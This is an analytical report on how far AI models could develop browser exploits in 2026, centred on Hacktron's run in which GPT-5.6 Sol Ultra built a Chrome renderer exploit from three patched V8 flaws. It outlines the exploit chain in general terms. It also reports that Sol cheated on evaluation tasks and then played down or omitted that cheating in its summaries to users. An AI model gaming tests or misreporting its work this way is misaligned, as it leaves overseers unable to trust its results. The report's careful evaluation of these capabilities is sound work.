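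In *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular, which tests how well AI models can attack computers, judged Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. This was a smaller improvement than OpenAI's scores might suggest. In Irregular's hardest test, models attack current software and devices without any hint of where the flaws are. Sol completed 19 of 197 challenges, and none of the nine in the most difficult group. It found serious, previously unknown flaws in a database system and several phone models, but GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe ones. Irregular also found that Sol still struggled with well-defended targets and performed worse when a task needed consistent reasoning over a long time.

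One of Irregular's cases is much closer to what Hacktron later attempted. Sol had to escape from a restricted environment for running programs. It looked through the software's public change history and noticed a fix that a developer had added 55 minutes before the test began, which the installed copy did not yet have. Sol worked out that the fix probably concerned security, built an exploit chain and escaped, five hours after the fix became public. The next release, which included the fix, came out four days later. Nobody had told Sol which fix to use, so it chose a good lead by itself, but this is only one case and the target was not Chrome.

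The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, also had early access to Sol. OpenAI reports that Sol scored 95 per cent on the institute's expert-level security puzzles, compared with 85 per cent for GPT-5.5, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was larger in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which Sol completed in seven of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks once it had been given access to them. Such an attack requires persistence and planning, but it is a different task from exploiting memory errors in a browser.

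The institute also saw Sol try to cheat in 12 per cent of its runs on security tasks, slightly less often than GPT-5.5. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, found so much cheating by Sol in its software tests that it did not consider the result reliable. OpenAI thought the cheating might be a side effect of training the model to be more persistent. Sol's behaviour in these tests gave anyone who had it work on an exploit for days reason to check the result carefully.

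### What to expect of Sol on 13 July

The day before Hacktron published its report, there was good reason to expect that Sol could turn many published V8 fixes into exploits against V8 alone. It had scored nearly as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and in Irregular's test it had turned a fresh fix into a working exploit within hours. A renderer exploit for a recent version of Chrome would have seemed possible but much less certain. Sol would have to choose from a large number of fixes, probably combine two flaws, and make the result work in a real browser. OpenAI and Irregular had just reported that Sol was weak at choosing well and at reasoning consistently over several days. A full chain would have been a surprise, since OpenAI had looked for one and Sol had not produced it.

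The amount of human help was the hardest thing to predict, because nobody had published how many hours an expert would have to spend with Sol to get a working browser exploit. ExploitBench allowed no human help, and OpenAI wrote that its VulnLMP runs had involved supervision and redirection but did not report how much. Sol was so far ahead of Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym that 20 hours of expert attention would have seemed too high a guess.

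## July 2026: the GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra experiment and its result

On 14 July 2026, five days after GPT-5.6 Sol became publicly available, Hacktron published a second report by Pedhapati. Its title in Hacktron's list of posts ends with "Exploit Development as We Know It Is Dead". Pedhapati had given three newer models a task similar to the one he gave Opus in April, and one of them, Sol in its Ultra setting, produced a working renderer exploit for a recent version of Chrome. He writes that this took three days, cost $1,596.89 in tokens and needed only "limited nudges".

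### The models and their settings

Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, ahead of the cheaper Terra and Luna. Users can choose how much effort it puts into a task, which mainly affects how long it reasons before acting. The settings include medium and the much higher max, which gives the model extra time to explore alternatives, run checks and revise its approach. Ultra, which OpenAI described in its June preview as going beyond what a single agent can do, adds parallel work by several agents. This uses more tokens but should finish hard tasks sooner and with better results.

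Sol Medium and Sol Ultra are the same model run at different effort levels and with different numbers of agents sharing the work. If Ultra completes a task and Medium doesn't, the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

OpenAI's own tests showed only a small difference between the Ultra setting and ordinary Sol. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done by typing commands, Ultra scored 91.9 per cent and ordinary Sol scored 88.8 per cent. On BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds information on the web, the scores were 92.2 and 90.4 per cent. But ordinary Sol was already close to the maximum on both, so Ultra had little room to do better.

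The third model was Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

### The task

Pedhapati based the task on ExploitBench. He gave each model V8's source code from Chrome 149.0.7827.201, the version he was using, and a copy of V8's small test program with the V8 sandbox on. He asked the models to look through V8's published security fixes and complete three stages.

The stages match the top three of ExploitBench's five tiers and contain the same 11 capabilities. In the first, the model builds primitives inside the V8 sandbox. In the second, it learns memory addresses outside the sandbox and becomes able to read and change memory there. In the third, it runs a command of its choice.

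Hacktron's task was harder than ExploitBench in one respect, because the models had to work out which of many fixes were worth pursuing. But they could drop an unpromising flaw and combine several good ones, and they had days to work.

Pedhapati fairly calls this version of Chrome "recent". PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 10 June that Chrome 149 was the latest stable release, and Pedhapati's copy was a later build of that version. He does not claim it was still the newest when he published.

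### Three runs and one success

| Model | Result | Total tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol Ultra | Completed all three stages | 2.10 billion | 6.06 million |
| Sol Medium | Pedhapati stopped it in the second stage | 430 million | 0.89 million |
| Grok 4.5 | Pedhapati stopped it in the second stage | 458 million | 5.18 million |

Sol Medium and Grok 4.5 both leaked addresses from outside the V8 sandbox, but neither could then freely read and change memory there. Pedhapati stopped them after a long time without progress. He writes that Sol Medium's work got much worse after a certain point and that it kept going back to approaches that had already failed.

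The three runs did not have equal budgets, so Medium or Grok might eventually have produced a working exploit. Ultra used almost five times as many tokens as Medium. Still, success with more time seems unlikely. Pedhapati described Medium as repeating itself, and a model doing that gains little from more time. Grok had also written nearly as much text as Ultra when he stopped it.

He reports only one run for each model, however, and luck can matter a good deal in this kind of work. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview exploited some flaws in one set of runs but not in the other. One success shows that Sol Ultra can write the exploit, but gives very little idea of how often it would succeed.

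Pedhapati's figure for the cost of the Ultra run, $1,596.89, is easier to check. Without discounts, the run would have cost about $10,600 at OpenAI's prices for Sol of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. But OpenAI charges 90 per cent less for input that it has recently processed and stored, and an agent sends mostly the same working record back to the model at every step. The bill comes to Pedhapati's figure if about 96 or 97 per cent of the input qualified for the discount, which is a plausible share for an agent that worked for three days.

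The figure covers only the tokens for the successful run. An attacker who did not know which model would succeed might also have had to pay for the two failed runs. The figure also leaves out Pedhapati's time. In April he put a price on his own effort, but in July he gave neither a price nor a number of hours.

### From a compiler mistake to the calculator

Sol's exploit combined three flaws, all of them in V8. It went through five steps:

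1. A flaw in one of V8's compilers let the page's script find objects in memory and forge new ones. Sol developed this into the ability to read and change everything inside the V8 sandbox.
2. Another flaw let the script read some memory outside the V8 sandbox. This revealed where Chrome's own code was, which operating systems deliberately make hard to predict.
3. The last of the three flaws gave the script a limited way to change memory outside the V8 sandbox.
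4. Sol used that limited power to take control of what the renderer would run next.
5. The renderer started the computer's calculator.

Sol Medium and Grok 4.5 got stuck between the second and third steps. Reading a few addresses outside the V8 sandbox is useful, but an attacker must also be able to change memory there to take over the process.

The finished exploit ran in Chrome and used ordinary parts of the browser that V8's test program lacks. In this respect, Sol went further than ExploitBench requires.

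Sol wrote the technical account of the exploit chain in Pedhapati's post, so it needs to be read with some caution. The April post also included a write-up by the model, and in one passage Claude tried to explain a test it had written to detect whether a flaw was active. It worked out that the test seemed to give the same result whether or not the flaw was active, but defended the test anyway. The April exploit still worked, so a model can evidently build a working exploit and explain part of it badly. Sol's account is therefore better evidence of which flaws it used than of exactly why each step succeeded.

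### What Sol did not have to find

All three flaws were n-days, with published fixes that Pedhapati's copy of Chrome did not yet have. The experiment therefore did not show that Sol could find an unknown flaw in Chrome, and the exploit would not have worked on a browser with all three fixes.

Sol didn't have to search for a flaw because it started from fixes, but it still had to find fixes that would be useful for an exploit and flaws that would work well together. In April, Pedhapati had to tell Claude which flaws to work on, but he says Sol chose its own in July.

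### How limited were the nudges?

The report is weakest on how much human help the model received. Pedhapati does not say how many nudges he gave, how long he spent on them or what they contained. A nudge could be a message telling the model to carry on or one telling it to try a different flaw, and only the second takes expertise.

In his April report, he called his part "purely operational", although he had chosen both flaws. If he understated his role in the same way in July, "limited nudges" could include a hint that saved the model days of work.

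Other parts of the July post suggest that Pedhapati helped much less this time. He was most surprised that Sol Ultra usually gave up on an idea and returned to another at the right time. He describes the main agent choosing which lines of work to pursue, rejecting wrong results from its sub-agents and combining the successful pieces, all of which he had to do himself for Opus. He also writes that most of the problems he had listed in April did not appear in this run. This account is probably fair, but "usually" and "most" allow for the possibility that he sometimes stepped in.

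He also made some useful decisions about the set-up. The three stages gave the model goals it could test along the way. He had every sub-agent run as Sol Ultra because he thought a weaker model's mistakes would become false assumptions in the main agent's record and could derail the whole investigation. A beginner might not have thought of this, but anyone who reads his post can now copy it.

A log of everything he typed during the three days would settle most of this, but the post does not include one.

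### Was the process sandbox on?

Pedhapati does not say whether Chrome's process sandbox was on during the test. The sandbox his post mentions is the V8 sandbox, which was on in the test program and which the model had to escape in the second stage. He calls the result a "full renderer exploit" at the start and later writes that Sol Ultra completed "a full Chrome chain", but these descriptions mean different things for ordinary Chrome.

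The process sandbox was probably off. All three flaws are in V8, and none of them bypasses the operating system's restrictions on the renderer. According to Hacktron in April, attacking a program with its process sandbox on requires a separate flaw to escape the sandbox. In Sol's write-up, the compromised renderer starts the calculator directly, which the process sandbox should have prevented. Pedhapati had also turned the process sandbox off in April, and he describes the July test as similar.

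This is an inference, because he could have left something out. But escaping the process sandbox would have been the most impressive part of the exploit, so he probably would have mentioned it.

ThreatCluster's *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra Constructs Chrome Exploit Chain* (2026), a news summary that appeared two days after the report, contradicts this, saying that the exploit opened the calculator "from a sandboxed Chrome renderer process". It offers no evidence and relies on two trade news sites rather than its own tests. The writer may have confused the two sandboxes, since Pedhapati says that the V8 test program had its sandbox enabled. The summary also gets the timeline wrong, with Hacktron giving the models their task on 15 July, the day after Hacktron published the result.

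Hacktron also posted a video of Sol Ultra completing the chain, but the video can settle the matter only if it shows the browser's settings or how Pedhapati started Chrome.

If the process sandbox was off, an attacker targeting an ordinary copy of Chrome 149 would have needed another flaw to get from the renderer to the rest of the computer. The result is still serious, but it is much less than "a full Chrome chain" suggests.

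Some programs do run Chrome's engine without this protection. Discord's main window did in April. PostHog, which makes website analytics software, ran Chromium with the process sandbox off to take screenshots of web pages. In *Breaking into PostHog*, Jaiswal explains that he had Claude write an exploit for a known V8 flaw, which was enough for him to run code on PostHog's live system and reach its database. To attack software like that, someone might need only an exploit of the kind Sol wrote.

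Playtech's *Un AI a ajutat cercetătorii să „spargă” Chrome în șase zile* reports that the security company Xbow also used Sol, with a good deal of human expertise and judgement, to build an exploit chain from three previously unknown flaws. This chain did get past the process sandbox.

### Why OpenAI had found no full chain

Before the release, OpenAI reported that Sol had produced no working full chain. Anyone who read this, perhaps in a summary such as ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 Sol as an Advanced AI for Cybersecurity*, and then saw Hacktron's headline could easily conclude that one of the companies was wrong.

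In VulnLMP, Sol had to look for unknown flaws, while Hacktron's models could start from a public list of fixes. An exploit built from known flaws does not meet OpenAI's criteria for a Critical rating, so Hacktron's result does not show that OpenAI should have rated Sol higher.

The two tests probably also differed in the barriers an exploit had to get past. OpenAI writes in its safety report that Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity against any of its targets "in standard configurations". Chrome's standard configuration includes the process sandbox, so an exploit that opens the calculator only when the sandbox is off would presumably not have counted as a full chain in OpenAI's test.

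Human help is harder to compare, because neither company reports how much it gave.

Hacktron's result fits poorly with OpenAI's view that Sol was limited mainly by weak judgement in developing exploits. Five days after the release, Sol Ultra had apparently picked three useful fixes out of V8's history, built primitives from them and combined them into a working exploit. The published fixes probably explain much of the difference, because every lead Sol followed began with a mistake that V8's developers had already thought worth correcting. Sol's judgement may be good enough when it knows a flaw is real, but not when it has to decide whether one exists.

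According to OpenAI's summary of its safety report, Sol can find flaws and "pieces of exploits" but could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. For known V8 flaws, "pieces" now seems an understatement, because Sol Ultra built everything an attacker would need to take over a renderer.

### Is exploit development dead?

Pedhapati draws the much broader conclusion from the run that exploit development is "largely a solved problem" for anyone with enough computing power and a somewhat stronger model. He sees most of the work as a search from a clear starting point to a clear goal, through many steps that a model can test one at a time. The model only has to find the next useful step, discard what fails and continue, without working out the whole exploit at once. He thinks this work suits a language model precisely because people find it tedious.

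He supports the argument with a chart of ExploitBench results in which scores rise with spending. He suggests that more spending lets an agent try more ideas at each step and learn from more failures.

The Ultra run is a good example of this, but his two other runs suggest it has limits. Sol Medium used 430 million tokens and stopped making progress well before the end. More tokens help only if the model does something new with them, as the ExploitBench results had also suggested. Pedhapati's argument partly allows for this, since he asks for a strong model as well as a large budget. Even so, "solved" is too strong a word for a task that only one of three runs completed.

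Pedhapati also suggests that a model as strong as Sol Ultra could plausibly write exploits from the fixes for other software. This seems likely for some programs. V8 is a hard target, but it is unusually convenient for a model to practise on because the source code, the fixes and a small test program are all public. If a program's maker publishes only the finished product, a model would first have to work out what an update had changed, and it might have no quick way to test its ideas. The experiment did not cover that kind of work.

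He expects human experts to remain, guiding models and exploring the possibilities with them, and writes that "the judgment stays human". This prediction looks a little cautious given his own account of the July run, in which he credits Sol Ultra with much of the judgment too.

### Evidence for the result, and the reaction to it

Pedhapati's post links to the exploit and the web page that launches it, and gives the exact version of Chrome and the fix for each flaw. A specialist could therefore check that the flaws existed and try the exploit on the same version. Pedhapati warns that some memory locations in the published files might be slightly wrong, so the exploit might fail at first even if everything he reports is true.

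The result is also plausible because Sol scored high on ExploitBench and had several agents, three days and a free choice of fixes. It would have been odd if Sol had been unable to exploit a single V8 flaw.

Nobody outside Hacktron appears to have published a reproduction of the exploit, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment to see whether Sol Ultra would succeed again. Running the published files would show whether the exploit works, but finding out how much Sol Ultra can do without expert help would require a new run with a record of every prompt.

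Google and OpenAI do not appear to have responded publicly to the report, and press coverage added little to it. ThreatCluster says a security researcher "confirmed" the result on 16 July, but this seems to refer to Pedhapati's own report rather than an independent check. ThreatCluster also says there were no reports of anyone using the exploit in real attacks.

Hacktron has a commercial interest in the subject because it is a start-up that sells AI tools for finding security flaws. It advertises some of them alongside its research on its *Security research & insights* page. One reviews changes to a customer's code before the customer adopts them. Another carries out a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system, for $350, and Hacktron compares it with rival tests that cost about $4,000. Hacktron's *About* page lists the April exploit among the company's achievements. Reports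 that AI has made attacks cheap are good advertising for Hacktron's cheap AI testing, and a title that declares exploit development dead attracts more readers than one about three known flaws in V8.

Hacktron does not always promote the newest models, though. In another post, *Why Mythos doesn't matter (for us)*, it argues that for most applications, running smaller models repeatedly can find more flaws for the same money than using the largest ones.

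Hacktron now works with OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) dates the announcement to 6 November, almost four months after the July report. Zayne Zhang, Hacktron's chief executive, writes in *Partnering with OpenAI* that Hacktron's researchers will look for flaws in OpenAI's systems, especially in their connections to other companies' services. In return, the researchers get broader access to OpenAI's most advanced models through a programme called Daybreak Red.

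There is no sign that OpenAI sponsored the experiment, although the July post now carries a banner about the partnership that could give new readers that impression. The two companies had dealt with each other before, however. Zhang writes that the partnership grew out of Hacktron's work in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, and Pedhapati had found critical flaws in OpenAI's Atlas browser. Hacktron has also been willing to embarrass OpenAI, and lists breaking into the ChatGPT accounts of OpenAI employees among its achievements.

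## How large the jump from Opus 4.6 was, and what explains it

The April and July runs both ended by opening the calculator, and they cost similar amounts. If Sol Ultra was the "huge jump" from Opus 4.6 that Pedhapati describes, most of the difference must be in how much the model did without his help.

### The two runs side by side

| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra |
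| Target | Chrome 138, nine major versions old | Chrome 149, a recent version |
| Process sandbox | Off | Not stated, probably off |
| Flaws used | Two, both already public | Three, all with published fixes |
| Who chose the flaws | Pedhapati | Sol, according to Pedhapati |
| Time | About a week | Three days |
| Tokens | 2.33 billion | 2.10 billion |
| Cost of tokens | $2,283 | $1,596.89 |
| Human help | About 20 hours | "Limited nudges", no hours given |
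| Outcome | Opened the calculator | Opened the calculator |

Sol Ultra used about 10 per cent fewer tokens than Opus and cost about 30 per cent less. Most of the saving came from cheaper tokens. A million tokens cost an average of 98 cents for Opus in April and 76 cents for Sol Ultra in July. Using fewer tokens accounted for about $226 of the $686 difference. The average price has little to do with a model's skill, since it depends on what each company charges and how much of the input qualifies for a discount. The 10 per cent figure is also approximate, because Anthropic and OpenAI divide text into tokens differently.

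The time fell by more than half. Some of the drop probably came from the change in human help, because a model that needs a person's help when it gets stuck has to wait until that person is awake.

The largest claimed change is in how much Pedhapati helped, and it is the only one for which he gives no July figure. In April, Hacktron valued his effort at $4,000, or about $200 an hour. How much the total cost fell from April's $6,283 depends on how many hours he spent in July. If he spent none, it fell by 75 per cent, to $1,597. At the same hourly rate, it fell by 43 per cent if he spent ten hours and by only 11 per cent if he spent 20.

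Tests without human help offer some indirect evidence. Only two of the 15 flaws that Opus 4.6 exploited in *ExploitGym* were in V8, and neither exploit worked once the researchers switched on defences such as the V8 sandbox. So Opus probably could not have built the April exploit without Pedhapati's help, or would rarely have succeeded. Sol's success rate in OpenAI's version of the same test was about 15 times as high as Opus's. The two companies tested the models slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The gap makes Pedhapati's claim that Sol needed much less help believable, but it doesn't show how much less.

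### How Sol Ultra divided the work

Sol Ultra's main agent started 74 sub-agents during Hacktron's run. The sub-agents wrote 4.04 million of the 6.06 million output tokens, which is two thirds, though Pedhapati puts it at roughly 70 per cent. Each sub-agent wrote about 55,000 tokens on average. Together, the agents read about 345 tokens for every one they wrote.

Pedhapati writes that older models mostly sent sub-agents to look around and report back. Sol gave them much larger jobs, such as building a complete primitive for reading memory, so the main agent mostly planned, checked and combined their work.

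Programming tools such as Cursor often give sub-tasks to a smaller, cheaper model, but Pedhapati ran every sub-agent as Sol Ultra. Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, costs a fifth as much as Sol. If Luna had done the sub-agents' work with the same number of tokens, the run would have cost about half as much.

Pedhapati's worry that a weaker sub-agent's mistakes would mislead the main agent seems most convincing for negative results. If a sub-agent wrongly reports that it has built a working primitive, the main agent can check by running the code. But if it wrongly reports that a flaw is useless, probably no agent will look at it again, and the run may lose its best lead. Pedhapati did not try a mixed team, however, so he cannot say how often this would happen or whether the cheaper sub-agents would still be worth using.

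### How it kept track for three days

The main agent went through 33 context compactions, about one every two hours. On average, each one replaced a working record of about 263,000 tokens with a summary of about 19,000. The sub-agents went through another 37 between them.

Pedhapati reports that Sol never seriously lost track of what it was doing, even though it so often lost more than 90 per cent of its record. Those losses could easily have made it forget what it had tried, as Opus did in April. He thinks the summary only needed to preserve an overview, because the details were still on disk, where the agents had been saving reports, test scripts, logs, debugger output and finished pieces of code throughout the run. The main agent could look at what each sub-agent had saved and work out the rest.

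Pedhapati concludes that work like this may not require a million-token context window or a model that keeps learning after training. That may be right for exploit development, where an agent mostly has to remember code and test results, which are easy to save in a file. It is less clear for work that depends on impressions that are hard to write down.

### The six April problems in July

Pedhapati reports a clear improvement in three of the six problems he had listed in April.

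Earlier problems included loss of context and guessing. Sol normally read the source code, studied the fix, wrote a small test and confirmed the result before relying on it. Hacktron's writer noticed far less guesswork than before, though he does not say there was none.

The third was recovering from dead ends. Sol Ultra still spent time on bad ideas, but it usually dropped them once the evidence was against them. Of the items on his list, this one has the strongest support from other tests. In *ExploitGym*, Opus 4.6 found nearly all its exploits within 30 minutes and made almost no further progress when the researchers gave it six hours. In OpenAI's version, Sol's success rate rose by about a third between two hours and six.

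But Sol Medium, the same model at a lower setting, kept repeating itself without making progress, much as Opus had. The new model alone therefore does not seem to explain the improvement, which may also depend on Ultra's longer reasoning or additional agents.

Pedhapati is more tentative about the harness, saying only that it seems to matter less. He points out that Mythos Preview came top of ExploitBench in a simple harness with no sub-agents or compaction. In a similar comparison by Lee and Brumley, switching GPT-5.5 to Codex gained it only one successful exploit, compared with Mythos Preview's 18 in the simple harness, but cut the average cost of an attempt from $51 to $10. This suggests that a better harness mostly saves money, while the model determines how far an attempt can get.

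However, an ExploitBench attempt ends after 300 turns, while Hacktron's run lasted three days. Without compaction, the main agent's record would have grown to about eight million tokens. The harness may matter as much as it did in April, but Pedhapati has to build less of it because Ultra does much of the coordination he had to arrange himself then.

He does not discuss the other two problems individually. One is cheating, and it is strange to omit it given how often outside testers had caught Sol doing it. OpenAI's safety report says that when the UK AI Security Institute gave Sol tasks with impossible targets, the model often played down its cheating or left it out of its summaries for the user, while calling it cheating in its own reasoning. A false result in the middle of Hacktron's run would probably have done limited harm, since the next stage would have failed. But Pedhapati's readers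 can't tell whether Sol tried any shortcuts or, if it did, who or what caught them.

The other is the time Pedhapati spent learning about whatever Opus was stuck on. If Sol rarely got stuck, he would rarely have had to do this, but he doesn't say whether that was the case.

### What else changed between April and July

Several differences between the runs make the July result more impressive than the table suggests. Opus could choose among bugs fixed over nine major versions, whereas Sol's target was recent and lacked far fewer fixes. Opus also had a published example for part of its exploit. According to its write-up in Hacktron's April post, the method for getting past the V8 sandbox came from a public bug report by Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's two creators. Pedhapati mentions no such example for Sol.

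Other differences make the jump less impressive. Pedhapati had already done a similar project and knew what tended to go wrong. In July he gave the models three stages with goals they could test, based on a benchmark that did not exist in April. Opus might have wasted fewer sessions if he had given it the same structure.

Pedhapati did not give Opus 4.6 the July task, which would have been the cleanest way to measure the jump, and he did not test any newer Claude model. Opus 4.8 scored well below Sol in OpenAI's ExploitBench table, so Sol would probably have beaten a current Opus model too, though perhaps by less than it beat Opus 4.6.

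The missing Claude models also make progress look faster than it was. Mythos Preview already existed when Pedhapati published his April report, and it was about as good as Sol on ExploitBench. The jump from Opus 4.6 to Sol therefore reflects a model of about that strength going on general sale, rather than the best models improving that much since April. In May, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to 12 months, but judging by ExploitBench, it took seven weeks.

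The role of luck is harder to judge, because each model has only one completed exploit. Lee and Brumley made three attempts at each flaw, and Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of the three on the flaws it could exploit. If Sol Ultra is about as reliable, another run might well fail. A single success in one attempt doesn't rule out even a success rate as low as 5 per cent.

Sol Medium's failure suggests that the Ultra setting made a difference, but Medium also had a much smaller budget. When Pedhapati stopped Medium, it had written less than half as much as Ultra's main agent alone. To separate the effect of the extra agents from that of longer reasoning, someone would have to run a single Sol agent at a high effort setting with Ultra's budget.

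### Is exploit development a search problem?

Pedhapati's claim that exploit development is "largely a solved problem" rests on comparing it to hill climbing, a search method that repeatedly looks for a small improvement on the current position. The comparison depends on the task having a clear start and goal, progress being checkable along the way, and more computing power allowing more attempts.

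Hacktron's task had a clear starting point (the published fixes) and a clear goal (running a command). An attacker looking for a zero-day has a much less clear starting point.

A program can also check many of the intermediate steps, as ExploitBench does, but the steps are not evenly spaced. When Mythos Preview succeeded, Lee and Brumley found that it could usually read and change memory inside the V8 sandbox by turn 60 but did not finish until somewhere between turns 110 and 200. During that stretch, an agent gets fewer signs of whether it is on the right track, and Sol Medium and Grok 4.5 both got stuck there.

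Reaching an intermediate step doesn't guarantee that the next one is possible, either. A flaw that lets an agent read some memory may never let it change any. An agent that gets stuck this way has to go back and try another route. Sol Ultra could usually do this, and Pedhapati's argument works only for models that can.

The benefit of more attempts depends on how likely each one is to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two-thirds of its attempts on flaws it could exploit, and at that rate three attempts would give a 96 per cent chance of at least one success. If a model cannot exploit a flaw at all, *p* is zero and more attempts do not help. In practice, a model's attempts are not independent, because it tends to repeat its mistakes.

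The test results are consistent with this, since tripling Sol's time in ExploitGym produced only about a third more exploits. Using different models may help more. The best model in *ExploitGym* exploited 157 flaws in two hours. All the models together exploited 239, counting the longer runs, because each could solve some tasks that the others could not.

Once a model is good enough, spending more gets more results, but with diminishing returns. That is a good reason to expect many more n-day exploits. It would be fair to call the problem "solved" if a buyer could choose a flaw, pay a known amount and be fairly sure of getting an exploit, but nobody has shown that for Chrome.

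### Heelan's experiments with a smaller target

Sean Heelan made a similar argument in January 2026 in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. He predicted that a group's ability to develop exploits and break into networks would soon depend on how many tokens it could use rather than how many hackers it employed.

Heelan tested agents based on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on QuickJS, a much smaller program than V8 that also runs JavaScript. He gave them a zero-day that another of his agents had found, so they had no fix or public exploit to learn from. He tested them in six scenarios with different defences and goals, such as writing a file or opening a command line. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four.

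Most of the tasks took less than an hour. Heelan limited each run to 30 million tokens, about $30 with Opus 4.5, which was enough for all but the hardest task. GPT-5.2 solved that one with 50 million tokens in just over three hours. The successful run cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents running in parallel. GPT-5.2's solution was new to Heelan. As the tasks got harder, he could keep finding solutions by spending more, and he ran out of budget before reaching the limit of the models' abilities.

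QuickJS has less than a tenth of the code of the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox and is far less complex. Heelan thought models would probably manage the larger engines soon, but that nobody could be sure without spending the tokens to find out. Six months later, Pedhapati tried this on Chrome, although he started from known flaws. Sol Ultra used 42 times as many tokens as GPT-5.2 had used on Heelan's hardest task, which gives a very rough idea of how much bigger the job was.

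Heelan sets two conditions for work that an attacker can scale up by buying tokens. The agent must be able to search for a solution without human help, and it must have a fast, accurate and automatic way to check its answer. In some of his experiments, for example, the test program waited for a network connection, which QuickJS cannot normally make, so a connection meant the exploit had worked. The April run met neither condition, because Pedhapati kept redirecting Opus and had to catch it cheating himself. The July run came much closer, but Pedhapati's nudges may have been part of the search, and he does not explain who or what confirmed each stage.

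Heelan adds that attacks are easier to automate when the agent can search offline. Someone developing a Chrome exploit can crash their own copy of the browser thousands of times without anyone noticing, but an attacker moving through a company's network may be caught after one mistake, which ends the attack. For this reason he thought his experiments provided much less evidence about the later stages of a break-in.

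Irregular's results for Sol are consistent with his view. According to OpenAI's safety report, Sol averaged 91 per cent on Irregular's shorter tests of finding and exploiting flaws, but only 56 per cent on the tests of evasion. Even if models solve exploit development, an attacker will still need to deliver the exploit and avoid detection afterwards.

### Search and judgement

OpenAI found that poor judgement limited Sol more than the breadth of its search did. This seems to be a problem for both Heelan and Pedhapati, because if exploit development is a search, a wider search should have helped.

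But judgement also determines how much there is to search. Suppose an exploit takes five steps and an agent sees ten plausible options at each, which makes 100,000 possible routes. If better judgement rules out half of the options at each step, only 3,125 routes remain, 32 times fewer. Real exploits are not this regular, but a modest improvement in judgement could plausibly help more than a much larger budget. Published fixes help in the same way, by ruling out many bad options before the agent starts.

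Experiments could show how far money can make up for weak judgement. Heelan asked AI companies to test their models on zero-days in hard targets such as Firefox, and to publish how many tokens they spent and how many exploits they got, even if there were none. OpenAI's test was close to what he wanted, but the company did not report how much compute Sol used, so outsiders cannot judge whether ten times as much might have produced a full exploit chain.

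Pedhapati expects people to keep supplying the judgement, and in July he still supplied some of it himself. He chose the target, set the three stages and decided when Sol Medium and Grok were no longer worth paying for. A program could probably have made that last decision by stopping any run that went too long without reaching a new stage. Choosing a worthwhile target and breaking the job into stages would be harder to automate.

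He also says that the expert's new role resembles the main agent's role over its sub-agents. This weakens his prediction. If a model can already plan the work of 74 sub-agents and reject their mistakes, a later one might do the same for the whole project, and he gives no reason why it couldn't.

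## July to December 2026: later exploits built with AI

By October, other researchers had used AI to build a browser exploit from unknown flaws, which Hacktron's July experiment did not test, and to get past Chrome's process sandbox, which Hacktron's exploit probably did not do. Most of these researchers also described their own part in the work more fully than Pedhapati had.

Two of the projects attacked Chrome itself. The security company Calif describes one in *Journey to Root, Episode I*, published in July. In *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, Dolan-Gavitt (2026) describes the other, an exploit chain that he and his colleagues at XBOW built in August. OpenAI reports in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with extra security training, found flaws in V8. The security company Searchlight Cyber used Sol Ultra to attack WordPress,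 the software behind hundreds of millions of websites, and describes the attack in *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026). RCE, or remote code execution, means running code on someone else's machine over a network.

| | Calif | OpenAI | XBOW | Searchlight Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Chrome | V8 | Chrome | WordPress |
| AI used | Gemini, Claude and Codex | GPT-5.6-Cyber | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra |
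| Unknown flaws | Five | Two | Three | Two |
| Furthest point reached | Chrome's graphics process | Outside the V8 sandbox | Outside the process sandbox | Code running on the web server |
| Time | Three months, part-time | Not given | Six days, after months of earlier work | About ten hours |
| Cost of AI | Not given | Not given | About $40,000 | About $25 of a subscription |
| People | Three | Not given | Mainly one | One |

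### Calif's chain and a four-word nudge

Calif's researchers had a reliable exploit by the first week of June, a month before GPT-5.6 went on general sale. Quang Luong, who found all five flaws, had almost no experience with browser research when he started. Calif estimates that a leading security company would once have needed six months to a year of full-time work to get the same result. Google paid the team $117,000 in rewards.

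Three of the flaws gave the team control of the renderer. The other two let it into the GPU process, which handles Chrome's graphics and has more access to the computer than the renderer. Calif calls this a full chain, though an attacker would still have had to get past the GPU process's own restrictions to control the whole computer.

The team tried to supply most of the ideas, direction and checking themselves. To find the flaws, they chose what information to give the AI, asked it for a shortlist of likely candidates, and discussed each one with it. Later, Claude and Codex worked more independently, tuning the exploit with very little guidance until it worked almost every time. Claude also got the team past an obstacle by suggesting a mathematical result they had not thought of using.

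When the exploit worked in V8's small test program, the researchers left Claude alone to make it work in Chrome. It tried many strategies and failed. Someone then typed a four-word prompt that named the missing idea, and Claude solved the problem immediately. The prompt would appear in a log as a single short nudge, but it took an expert to write. Sol Ultra also had to get its exploit working in Chrome, and Pedhapati's "limited nudges" could have included one like this.

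### Unknown flaws in V8

GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 10 August, came closer to a zero-day version of Hacktron's result. It found two flaws in V8 that together could corrupt memory and escape the V8 sandbox. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the flaws and reported them to Google. An attacker using them would still have been inside the process sandbox.

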